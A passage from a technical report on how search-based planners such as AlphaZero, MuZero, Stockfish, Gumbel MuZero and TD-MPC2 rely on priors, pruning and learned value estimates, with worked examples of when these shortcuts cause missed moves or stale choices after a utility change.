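| 50 | 0.170 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 800 | 0.0441 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 0.00395 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

But the search can learn B's value only by visiting B, and until then it has to work with an assumed one. If all N simulations so far have gone to A, the two totals are

A: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.999 × √N/(1 + N)

B: starting value + 1.25 × 0.001 × √N

Suppose the program starts unvisited actions at 0.5, the same value as A. The values and the factor 1.25√N then cancel, and B's total is higher once 0.001 > 0.999/(1 + N), which means N > 998. B therefore gets its first visit after about 1,000 simulations.

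If unvisited actions start at 0, as in Frankston and Howard's algorithm, B's bonus also has to make up the missing 0.5. That requires 0.00125 × √N > 0.5, so N has to exceed 160,000. A still has a bonus of about 0.003 at that point, which raises the figure to 162,000. In MuZero, c grows slowly with N, and with the constants Schrittwieser gives, the search would first try B after about 44,000 simulations.

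After 100,000 simulations, the formula for known values gives B 99% of the visits, while a search that uses a constant c and starts from zero has never tried B. That search plays A, and its estimate of A is correct. The outcome is the same as in the two-door example, where the planner evaluated only doors with a prior above 0.2, although here nobody chose a threshold.

The starting value of zero does the most harm when the agent expects to win, because untried actions then look worse than A and the search is slow to try those with a low prior. If A were worth −0.5 instead, an untried action at 0 would look better than A almost at once, and B would get its first visit after four simulations.

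### Training on the search's own choices

AlphaZero learns its prior from its own searches. It plays against itself and stores, for each position, the visit shares and the eventual winner. It then trains the prior to predict the visit shares and the value estimate to predict the winner, and plays the next games with the updated network. The visit shares are usually a better policy than the prior that guided the search, because they reflect what the search found. Training towards them improves the prior, and a better prior makes the next search more efficient.

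If the search never visits an action, the action's visit share is zero, so training lowers its prior and makes a later visit even less likely. Grill and colleagues point out that the training target improves only for actions the search has sampled at least once, and that a deterministic selection rule may need a very large simulation budget to sample some actions even once. AlphaZero trained with 800 simulations per move, too few to reach B even in the more favourable version of the example. Halving B's prior then roughly doubles the number of simulations needed before the search first tries B if unvisited actions start with the same value estimate as A, and quadruples it if they start at zero.

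The standard remedy is root noise. In training, the program replaces the prior at the root with

0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

where η comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a random way of dividing one unit of probability among the actions. With two actions, η(B) averages 0.5, so B's prior rises on average from 0.001 to 0.126. At that prior the first visit comes after 22 simulations, even from a starting value of zero. If the value network then recognises that B is good, the search keeps returning to it and the prior begins to learn the move.

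With more actions, each one gets less help from the noise. A parameter of the Dirichlet distribution controls how unevenly it divides the probability, and DeepMind set it to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. According to *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*, a paper from Harvey Mudd College, this was the only setting DeepMind changed from game to game, and choosing it well considerably improved play at Connect Four. At 0.03, a typical draw concentrates the noise on roughly a dozen of the 361 points of an empty Go board, so the search will properly examine a neglected move only in occasional games.

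Root noise also helps only in positions that self-play reaches, and programs normally turn it off outside training. A network can therefore keep a badly wrong prior for a position that its training games seldom reached. In planners that learn their own model, such as MuZero, a prior that keeps the search on familiar actions can also hide the model's errors, a problem covered in a later section.

### How often search repairs the prior

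Chess endgames are a good place to measure this because databases called tablebases contain the exact result of every position with few pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

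The six four-piece endgames contain 20.6 million positions. Without search, the stronger of two networks chose a losing or wasteful move in 47,581 of them, about one in 430. With 400 simulations per move, it made 714 such mistakes, about one in 29,000. The weaker network, taken from very early in training, made 2.06 million mistakes without search and 172,000 with it. Search removed 98.5% of the stronger network's mistakes and 92% of the weaker one's, so it did more than compensate for a poor prior.

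When the correct move has a reasonable prior, a few simulations can be enough to find it. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position in which Leela's prior put 61% on a knight move and 16% on a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in two. The search turned to the sacrifice after 11 simulations and found the mate after 15. In another position, AlphaZero's prior put 30% on one move and 10% on a better one, and after 64 simulations it rated the better move highest.

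Search can also replace a correct prior with a mistake. Haque and colleagues show a position in which advancing a pawn to d4 wins and a king move to b3 only draws. The prior slightly favoured the pawn move, by 0.356 to 0.348. But the value network rated the position after the king move higher, by 0.146 to 0.105, and Leela played the king move at every budget they tested up to 1,600 simulations. The tree was deep enough to confirm the win only after about 2,200 simulations, and Leela played the pawn move from 2,700 onwards. In a second position, the prior and the value network both favoured a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning one.

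These cases complicate any argument for removing the prior. At small search budgets, the Q values weighed against it are mostly averages of another network's estimates, and the prior is sometimes the better guide. In the pawn position, a weaker prior would have made the mistake more likely. The endgame results are also a weak test of extreme priors, since in each position that Haque and colleagues examine closely, the right and wrong moves had similar priors and the search could compare them early.

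### Move 78

The best-known suspected blind spot is from March 2016, when AlphaGo was leading the Go champion Lee Sedol by three games to none. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that Lee's move 78 in the fourth game disrupted the program's play, and that Lee went on to win. According to Gigaom, the programmers later found that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing that move at one in 10,000.

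With a prior that low, the selection rule would have steered the search away from move 78. Suppose another reply for Lee had a prior of 0.5 and the same starting value. The search would visit that reply about 5,000 times before trying move 78 once, and most positions below the root get far fewer visits. AlphaGo therefore probably planned its earlier moves without considering move 78.

However, the low prior cannot fully explain the loss. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, tweeted that the mistake came at move 79, when Lee's move was already on the board and AlphaGo was searching from the position after it. In another tweet, reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, he said that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply only at move 87. So for several moves, AlphaGo also misjudged the position on the board. That June, Aja Huang, a member of the team,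 said they had repaired the weakness, according to an article about AlphaGo on O'Reilly's site.

Move 37 of the second game is a counterexample from the same match. Google gave it the same odds, one in 10,000, but AlphaGo played it. If both figures came from the network that guided the search, the search overcame a tiny prior in that game, though it may have failed to do so in another.

### Blind spots in Nim

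Nim allows a more exact diagnosis because a simple formula gives the best move. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A winning move leaves heap sizes that total zero when written in binary and added without carrying. Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style players on boards with five, six and seven heaps, using 50 to 100 simulations per move.

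In the opening position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the five-heap player's prior put 97.9% on the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of nine. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it put 97.4% on a losing move, taking eight counters from the heap of nine. In the XOR sum of the other heaps, the two fives cancel and 1 and 3 make 2, so the only winning move is to take seven counters from the nine and leave two. Zhou and Riis then ran much longer searches and recorded the share of simulations that went to the winning move.

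| Heaps | Prior of the favourite, a losing move | 64 simulations | 1,024 | 65,536 | 4.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 | 97.4% | 1.56% | 0.09% | 0.0015% | 0.00021% |
| 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10 | 47.4% | 4.68% | 0.29% | 53.7% | 99.1% |

Zhou and Riis attribute the five-heap failure to an overconfident prior, but the percentages suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In counts, the search visited the winning move once in its first 64 simulations, not again by simulation 65,536, and about nine times in 4.2 million. If the value network had scored the resulting position as won on the first visit, the move's Q would have jumped to nearly 1 while every alternative was losing, and the search would have returned to it immediately. The value network must have undervalued the position, and the move's tiny prior then delayed the second visit that could have started to correct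 the error.

With six heaps, the move with the highest prior probability was also a losing move, but that probability was lower. The winning move still had only three visits after 1,024 simulations. After 65,536, it had more than half of the visits, so a long enough search corrected this error.

The seven-heap player failed for a different reason. At the opening position, its prior was nearly uniform and its value estimates were all close to zero, so the search tried every move but had little information to distinguish them. After 4.2 million simulations, none of the three winning moves had much more than 1% of the visits.

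Nim is an unusually hard game for neural networks because changing one heap by a single counter can reverse the result. Zhou and Riis confirmed this with two experiments. When they replaced the five-heap player's networks with lookup tables, the prior's accuracy roughly doubled, to about 80%. When they changed the rules so that each player could take only from certain heaps, which removes the need for binary arithmetic, the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. Blind spots this severe may therefore be much rarer in games where similar positions tend to have similar values.

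In a chess game against the conventional engine Stockfish, Leela missed a forced mate in five, and more than a million simulations did not find it. The first move of the mate had the second-highest prior, 16.5%, so the search must have visited it many times. The error was probably in the prior or value of a later move in the line. Zhou and Riis note that conventional chess search, which does not use a learned prior to allocate its search, would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

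### Improving the prior and leaving the search alone

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) come close to testing whether a better prior would change what an agent does if its search stayed the same. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Exact solvers exist for both games at the sizes they used.

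One group of players had ordinary AlphaZero training. For the other, Kong and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the prior for predicting the solver's best moves. They did not change the search, the self-play procedure or the value targets. Each row of the table covers 60 games per group.

| Game | Best moves, ordinary | Best moves, with solver | Flawless games, ordinary | Flawless games, with solver |
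|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 0 | 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 0 | 60 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 | 0 |

On the larger Chomp board, the agents went from choosing a best move less than half the time to playing every game perfectly. The gain in Connect Four was smaller, but the first mistake still came about four moves later on average. Training the prior with the solver's knowledge changed the agents' moves a great deal, even though the Chomp agents had 800 simulations per move to work out the consequences.

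The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the prior. The prior and the value estimate share most of one network, so training the prior can also change the values. Players with a better prior also generate different games to learn from. The improvement was less complete away from the usual lines of play. On 35 randomly generated positions from the larger Chomp board, the solver-trained players chose a best move 29 times, against 14 for the ordinary players.

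The training runs were also short, with ten rounds of self-play for Chomp and twenty for Connect Four, so the weak ordinary players are poor evidence about a fully trained AlphaZero. In Connect Four, a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones. Haque and colleagues would have accepted such a move, so the 78.5% figure is not comparable with Leela's error rates.

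### Changing the selection rule

If visit counts only approximate the policy y, a planner could compute y directly. Grill and colleagues modified MuZero to compute y and use it when choosing moves, searching and training the prior. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the modified version performed far better than the original with 5 simulations per move and about equally well with 24 or more. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using y as the training target. Visit shares are a crude target in that case because five visits cannot cover every action when there are up to 18.

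Weichart (2025) reports in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the original rule is still the usual choice. Weichart applies Grill and colleagues' analysis in reverse to derive a version with a prior from an established exploration bonus without one. The main result is two rules that give more simulations to actions whose simulated values vary widely. They matched or beat their counterparts that ignore variance across several benchmarks, without extra computation.

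These rules still scale every bonus by the prior or its square root, so an action with a tiny prior can still go unvisited for a long time. A rule with a stronger theoretical basis does not necessarily shorten the delay. One of the rules that Weichart uses for comparison, proposed by Grill and colleagues, has the bonus c · √(p(a) · log N / (1 + n(a))). The square root reduces the disadvantage of a small prior, but log N grows extremely slowly. In the example with A and B, with the same c and a starting value of zero, B's first visit would require √(0.001 × log N) to reach 0.4, which means log N = 160, or about 10⁶⁹ simulations.

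Frankston and Howard change the search more radically, so that values do not affect where it goes. Their algorithm divides each position's simulations among its actions in proportion to the prior, rounding at random. Once the tree is complete, the algorithm works back from the leaves to the root, using the formula for y to turn priors and values into a policy. Because the shape of the tree does not depend on what the search finds, a graphics card can evaluate a whole layer of positions at once. An Othello search of 1,024 simulations took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390, and training reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

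In the example, a search with 800 simulations would use one on the root and give B an average of 799 × 0.001 ≈ 0.8. B would get a visit in about four searches out of five, however good A looked. If the value network correctly rated B at 0.9 on that one visit, the formula would give B about 89% of the final policy. In the remaining searches, B would get no simulations and a final probability of zero. The prior has more control over which actions this search explores than it has in AlphaZero, yet an unlikely action can end up with most of the final probability because of one good evaluation, which would be the network's estimate of a single position with no search beneath it.

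With a prior of 0.00001, B would be visited in fewer than one search in a hundred. This happens constantly in planners for games and robots with very many actions. Some of these planners, including Gumbel search and methods that sample a set of actions from the prior, limit the search to a subset of actions from the start.

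## Pruning and the choice of which actions to consider

A low prior delays an action's first evaluation, while pruning removes the action from the search regardless of its outcome. In the earlier example, action B had a true value of 0.9 but a tiny prior, and a long enough search would still have tried it. If the planner had pruned B at the start, it would never have tried B, however long it searched.

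Some pruning rules drop an action only when it provably cannot affect the choice. Others rely on a rule of thumb or a trained network and can change what the agent does.

### Pruning that cannot change the answer

Conventional chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which is sound, meaning that it never changes the value the search returns. Suppose a program is choosing between moves A and B and assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. The two replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, whatever the other reply leads to, so the program can choose A without examining that reply.

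With 30 legal moves in every position, a search six half-moves deep (three turns per player) ends in 729 million positions. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha-beta evaluates only about 54,000 of them.

A learned network can set the order in which the program examines moves. If the order is poor, the search takes longer but returns the same value. The network can affect which move the program chooses only by breaking ties between equally good moves, or by slowing the program so much that it has to search less deeply. Alpha-beta also prunes based on the current scores, so changing the utility function changes the pruning.

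### Null moves and zugzwang

Until the mid-1970s, most chess programs considered only a few "plausible" moves in each position. According to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008), once programs that examined every move could search five half-moves deep, they often beat the selective programs, which overlooked too many tactics. Heuristic pruning returned in the early 1990s with a safer method, null-move pruning.

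A null move is a pass, which the rules of chess forbid. Null-move pruning assumes that passing is never better than the best legal move. Suppose the program has already found that the opponent can hold the player to a value of β by choosing a different line earlier. The program lets the player pass and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the player still gets at least β, then by this assumption the best legal move would do at least as well, and the opponent would avoid this position. The program therefore drops the position after scoring only the outcome of the forbidden pass, so one shallow search replaces up to thirty or so deeper searches of legal moves.

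The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. In a simple example, White has a king on d6 and a pawn on c7, and Black has a king on c8.

- If it is Black's turn, the only legal move is king to b7. White plays king to d7, promotes the pawn and wins.
- If it is White's turn, the game is a draw. White can protect the pawn only by playing king to c6, which leaves Black with no legal move and ends the game in stalemate. After any other move, Black takes the pawn.

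Suppose it is Black's turn, and White could have chosen another line that leaves White one pawn ahead, so β is −1 from Black's side. If Black passes, White can only draw, which scores 0. Since 0 is higher than −1, the program drops the position as too good for Black. White then chooses the other line and misses a forced win in this one.

Engines guard against this in several ways. They do not try a null move when the player is in check or directly after another null move. Most also rule it out when the player has only a king and pawns, or very few pieces, so they would not use it for Black here. But zugzwang can occur with more pieces. In two games of their 1971 match, Bobby Fischer put Mark Taimanov in zugzwang while Taimanov still had a knight.

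David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's own guard against zugzwang is a verification search. When passing reaches β, which suggests that the program can prune the position, the program still searches the real moves, to a depth one half-move less than planned. It prunes on null moves as usual within that search. If no real move reaches β, the position is a zugzwang, and the program searches it again at full depth.

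They compared this method with ordinary null-move pruning at different values of R, the number of half-moves by which the program shortens the search after a pass. The table's second column gives the total for 138 test positions searched ten half-moves deep, and the other columns come from separate collections of checkmate problems.

| Method | Positions searched | Mates in four found, of 434 | Mates in five found, of 353 |
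|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 11.0 billion | 433 | 347 |
| R = 2 | 1.9 billion | 385 | 292 |
| R = 3 | 0.9 billion | 379 | 286 |
| R = 3 with verification | 1.4 billion | 431 | 340 |

Zugzwang probably explains few of the missed mates, because David-Tabibi and Netanyahu left out positions in which either side had only a king and pawns. The shortened search is a more likely cause. To find a mate in four, their program searched eight half-moves, so seven remain after the attacker's first move. If the defender then passes, R = 1 leaves five half-moves, just enough for the attacker's other three moves and the two replies between them. R = 2 leaves four, which is too few to reach the mate, so the program treats the defender as safe. A defender in check cannot pass, which may be why the program still found most of the mates.

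The Chessprogramming wiki reports that Marco Costalba, a developer of the chess engine Stockfish, similarly says that verification search has almost nothing to do with zugzwang. Developers are still adjusting the null move itself. A July 2026 change to Stockfish, listed in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026), makes the depth reduction vary with the engine's evaluation of the position.

### Plaskett's puzzle

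In Plaskett's puzzle, White appears to be losing but has a forced win that begins with a knight check. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970. When the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in 1987, only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it.

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14. At a depth of 30 half-moves, the engine rated Black 2.84 pawns ahead and did not list the winning move among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it put that move first and rated White 3.99 pawns ahead. In a corrected version of the puzzle, White can force checkmate in 15 moves, or about 30 half-moves, but Stockfish found the mate only at depth 37. The engine has not necessarily searched every line to the depth it reports.

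Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to Stockfish's shortcuts, probably to one that searches moves less deeply if they come late in the engine's ordering. White's third move, a bishop check that gives up a knight, probably comes late because the alternatives leave White with more material. Stockfish does prune some lines outright, but each of these rules stops applying beyond a certain depth, so a wrongly pruned line comes back if the search continues. In practice, this pruning works more like a low prior than permanent removal.

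Leela Chess Zero, the AlphaZero-style engine from the previous section, did not solve the corrected puzzle after searching 60 million positions. Judging by the engines' relative speeds at a leading computer chess tournament, this was 34 times the computation Stockfish had. Leela's prior was 7.4% for the winning move, a knight check, and 15.8% for a knight capture. Of the positions it searched, 7.4% followed the check and 92.5% followed the capture. The capture's prior was only about twice as high, yet it got more than twelve times as many positions, so most of the imbalance must have come from Leela's value estimates. These are low for the check until the search has found the entire mate.

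When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching another 5.5 million positions. In its failed attempt, it had already searched about 4.4 million positions after that move, so it may have been fairly close to a solution.

### Drawing candidates from the policy

A simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 31 settings for each has about 2 × 10³¹ possible actions at every step, so its planner has to leave out nearly all of them. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero for such problems. At each position in the search tree, the algorithm draws K actions from the policy network and searches only those.

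The search also has to correct for how it chose its candidates. The policy has already influenced which actions come up and how often, so using its probabilities again as priors in the selection rule would count them twice. When the draws come straight from the policy, Sampled MuZero instead gives each candidate a prior equal to its share of the draws. With K = 20 draws, an action with probability 0.5 comes up about ten times and gets a prior of about 0.5. An action with probability 0.01 usually doesn't come up, but if it comes up once, it gets a prior of 0.05. Averaged over many searches, each action's prior equals its original probability.

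The correction cannot help an action when the search leaves it out. If each draw has probability p of picking an action, K independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 20, this is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

| Probability of the action | Missed with K = 20 | Missed with K = 50 | Missed with K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

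The planner would need 299 draws for a 95% chance of including an action with probability 0.01. Running more simulations on the same candidates does not change these figures. An agent that can take the action at any of several later steps gets a new set of draws at each one, but some actions are available at only one step.

In the two-door example, the agent's prior was 0.9 for door L and 0.1 for door R. If it drew five candidates from this prior, it would miss R 59% of the time. In those cases, it would go left after the swap of coffee and tea without having scored R, and this would happen just as often if R led to something a thousand times better. If the prior only added a bonus to each score, a large enough difference in value would outweigh it.

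Hubert and colleagues prove that the sampled search approaches the full one as K grows, and that the variance of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The error can be especially large when the full search would favour actions that the policy seldom proposes, so during training they add the same kind of root noise as AlphaZero to the distribution they sample from.

In Go, which has 362 possible actions including a pass, searching over 50 candidates performed nearly as well as a MuZero that considered every action. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, two candidates were too few but three worked well. Hubert and colleagues ran each experiment once per setting and trained every policy on the reward that the search was maximising. The results therefore show that a policy can propose good candidates for the goal it was trained on, which is easier than proposing them for a new goal.

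### Gumbel MuZero and its guarantee

Planning over only the most probable actions can be worse than not planning. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions whose values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose policy probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that samples from its policy gets 0.2 on average. A planner that perfectly evaluates only the two most probable actions and takes the better one always gets 0.

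Their planner, Gumbel MuZero, chooses its candidates at random but never draws the same one twice:

1. For each action a, draw a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and add it to the logarithm of the action's policy probability.
2. Take the n actions with the highest totals as candidates. This is equivalent to drawing n different actions from the policy, one after another.
3. Find the value q(a) of each candidate by search.
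4. Choose the candidate with the highest g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a)), where π(a) is the policy probability and σ is any increasing function.

In the three-action example with n = 2, the good action is among the candidates 49% of the time, compared with 36% for two independent draws. If σ weights the values heavily enough, the planner gets about 0.49 on average.

The guarantee is that the chosen action's expected value is at least that of an action drawn from the policy network:

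E[q(chosen action)] ≥ Σₐ π(a) · q(a)

The action with the highest total in step 1 is a random draw from the policy, and it is always among the candidates. If the planner chooses a different candidate in step 4, that candidate had a lower total before the values were added, so its value must be higher than the first action's. Therefore, for every draw of the random numbers, the planner's choice is at least as good as the policy's.

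The guarantee holds if the search finds each candidate's value correctly, and it compares the planner only with its own policy. The best action may not be among the candidates. A planner with n = 1 just samples from its policy and still satisfies the guarantee. If the reward changes, the inequality still holds as long as the search finds the new values, but the planner then only has to match a policy that was learned for the old reward.

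When the search can only estimate values, Gumbel MuZero spreads its simulations over several rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) applies the AlphaZero version to chemical engineering, with 200 simulations and 16 candidates. All 16 get 3 simulations each, the best 8 get 6 more each, the best 4 get 12 more each, and the last 2 get 28 more each. This pruning uses predicted outcomes, but after only 3 simulations it can drop an action whose advantage appears only deep in the tree.

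When training Gumbel MuZero, Danihelka and colleagues give each action the search did not try an estimate of the policy's average value. An action's absence from the search therefore doesn't count as evidence against it, as it does in AlphaZero's training.

Gumbel MuZero helps most when simulations are scarce. On a 9 × 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero learned with two. These limits applied during training in both games, but the Go players used 800 simulations per move when Danihelka and colleagues measured their strength. With 400 simulations on full-size Go and chess, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero. Two candidates per move can be enough for learning because training revisits similar positions many times and draws new candidates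 each time, but an agent making a single decision draws its candidates only once.

*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lets the planner sample actions twice within the same decision. The planner searches eight candidates, shifts the policy's probabilities towards the best one, and then searches that one again alongside seven new ones. It never discards the best candidate it has found, though according to the paper this alone does not guarantee a better policy. Across 14 simulated humanoid tasks, a second round improved the average score, but four rounds did no better than two, possibly because the candidates had become too similar. Performance fell when the planner had fewer candidates and simulations. With 21 controls, there are 2 × 10³¹ possible actions, and two rounds cover at most 15 of them. Searching so few probably works because similar joint movements usually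 have similar effects, which is not true of moves in Nim or chess.

### People who stop at a loss

People also prune when they plan. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to plan sequences of two to eight moves between six states. Every move gained or lost a known amount. Some moves brought a large loss (70, 100 or 140, depending on the volunteer's group), which could be followed by a gain of 140.

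The group with losses of 140 always had an equally good sequence that avoided them, so refusing to look past a large loss cost nothing. In the other two groups it cost money, most of all when the loss was only 70. Huys and colleagues fitted models to the choices to estimate how often each person stopped planning ahead at a given point. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. The researchers found no sign that people pruned less in the groups where pruning lost them money.

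Loss aversion could produce similar choices. A loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 40 in total. A person who stops thinking at the loss values the sequence at −100, and so does a person who considers the entire sequence but weighs the loss as if it were 240. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains of the same size, but models that allowed for this still fitted better when they also included pruning.

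This is good evidence that pruning can add its own preference, here against passing through a large loss, whatever comes afterwards. However, the groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between them. The volunteers did not always prune. In one three-move problem they accepted a large loss to reach the gain that followed, but they tended to avoid the same loss when those three moves came at the end of a five-move plan.

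Stockfish has a comparable rule, futility pruning. As Maharaj and colleagues describe it, the engine stops examining a line if the position is much worse than what the player can already get from another line. A sacrifice looks like a loss until the search reaches the payoff, so at shallow depths such a rule can make an engine avoid sacrifices even though its utility function doesn't penalize them.

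## Learned value estimates in place of predicted outcomes

A planner that has pruned its actions still has to evaluate the ones that remain, and an action can have consequences for a long time. A walking robot's next step affects every step after it. Most planners for such tasks predict outcomes only a few time steps ahead, then add a value estimate, a learned network's guess of the total reward still to come, instead of predicting later outcomes.

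### How much of the score is a guess

With a value estimate V, the planner scores a plan of H actions as

score = r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1) + γ^H · V(s_H)

Here r₀ to r_(H−1) are the rewards the world model predicts for each step, and s_H is the state it predicts at the end of the plan. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. V has the same place as the terminal cost F in model-predictive control, but a network learns it from experience.

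V usually supplies most of the score. If a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, its discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a three-step horizon, predicted rewards contribute 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 ≈ 2.97, and V supplies the other 97% or so. With PlaNet's horizon of 12 steps, V would still supply 89%. Predicted rewards would not make up half of the total until the horizon reached 69 steps.

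These shares overstate V's influence in some situations and understate it in others, because a planner only compares plans. If every candidate plan ends in an equally valuable state, V cancels out and only the predicted rewards affect the choice. But the predicted rewards often don't differ much over three steps, and then the choice depends almost entirely on V.

### Temporal-difference learning

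The usual way to train V is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′ and receives a reward r, training moves V(s) towards the target

r + γ · V(s′)

The target uses the network's own estimate of the next state's value, a practice called bootstrapping. This lets the network learn from single steps before the final outcome is known.

Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C in order and gets a reward of 1 on leaving C. Let γ be 0.9, let every value start at 0, and let each update replace the old value with the target. On the first walk only V(C) changes, to 1. On the second, V(B) becomes 0.9, and on the third, V(A) becomes 0.81. If someone then removes the reward, V(A) takes another three walks to return to 0. Boyalakuntla and colleagues shorten this delay by using targets that add up three rewards before bootstrapping, which would let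 V(A) reflect the change after one walk.

The values that V converges to depend on how the agent behaves during these walks. For a policy p, V^p(s) is the average discounted reward that p would collect from s onwards. A trained V therefore summarises the rewards that one policy earned under one reward function. Like the stored action scores in the two-door example, it contains no record of which outcomes produced those rewards.

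This matters as soon as someone changes the utility function. Suppose that door L now leads to a room where the agent gets a coffee at every step, and door R to a room where it gets a tea at every step. Coffee is worth 1 and tea 0.5, γ is 0.99, and V has learned the correct values of 100 and 50 for the two rooms. An engineer then swaps the utilities of the drinks. A planner that receives its first drink at once and looks three steps ahead computes

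L: 0.5 × 2.97 + 0.97 × 100 = 98.5

R: 1 × 2.97 + 0.97 × 50 = 51.5

and keeps going left. Tea would have to be worth about 16.8 per cup, nearly 34 times as much as coffee, before the planner switched doors. With a horizon of 69 steps it would switch immediately. V contained no error before the swap, so a more accurate network would not have helped.

### TD-MPC2

The best-known planner of this kind for robots is TD-MPC2, which the section on model-predictive control mentioned for its short horizon. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, build it from five networks:

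- An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, a list of numbers meant to hold what matters for control.
- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- A reward predictor estimates the reward for each step.
- A Q-network estimates the total reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the learned policy afterwards.
- The learned policy proposes actions. Its training pushes it towards actions that the Q-network rates highly, while keeping some randomness.

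At each decision, TD-MPC2 searches with MPPI, the sampling method described earlier, which weights candidate action sequences by their scores. Some candidates come from the policy and the rest from a distribution initialized from the previous plan. The dynamics model rolls each candidate forward for three steps, and the reward predictor scores those steps. The Q-network then estimates the value of the last state, using the action the policy would take there.

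Hansen and colleagues add the Q-network because, without it, planning over a short horizon finds plans that are good only for the next few steps. An earlier version of the planner, in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), began training with a horizon of one step and lengthened it gradually, because predictions from an untrained model would have misled the search.

With a single set of settings, TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods across 104 simulated control tasks, and one version with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks at once. TD-MPC2 uses three of the shortcuts described in this report (a policy prior, a warm start and a value estimate), and the value estimate also depends on the policy.

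### The policy that proposes and the planner that acts

TD-MPC2 trains its Q-network on recorded steps. The planner chose the action in each recorded step, but the target then continues with an action from the policy:

r + γ · Q(s′, p(s′))

The Q-network therefore estimates what would happen if the policy took control after one step. The policy never takes control, because the agent plans again at every step.

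*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's policy acting alone with the full planner. On an easy task, making a simulated two-legged walker run, the two performed about equally well. On tasks that required a humanoid or a dog to run, the policy struggled to improve while the planner performed well, and planning improved on the policy's proposals by a margin that kept growing during training. In these tasks, the terminal value thus estimates the future return of a much weaker agent than the one acting. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies the same mismatch and argues that it can make the resulting behaviour suboptimal.

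Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, split the resulting error into two parts. If V is the network's estimate, V^p the true return of the policy and V^π the true return of the planner, then

V − V^π = (V − V^p) + (V^p − V^π)

The first bracket is estimation error, the network's failure to learn its target. The second is called actor-divergence bias, and it remains even if the network learns its target perfectly.

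Suppose that from state A the policy would earn 40 and the planner 90, and that the network predicts 55. The estimation error is +15 and the actor-divergence bias is −50, so the prediction is 35 below what the planner would earn. From state B, the policy and the planner would both earn 60, and the network predicts 60. If the rewards on the way to each state are equal, the planner chooses B and earns 30 less than it would have from A. It would make the same choice with a perfect estimate of V^p, because the policy would earn 40 from A and 60 from B.

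When the planner is better than the policy, the second bracket is negative. An overestimate in the first bracket can then partly cancel it, so the total error can be small even when both parts are large.

### Errors that planning hides

An agent can correct an overestimate by acting on it. If a state looks better than it is, the agent goes there, receives less reward than expected and lowers its estimate. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-state example to show how planning can prevent this correction.

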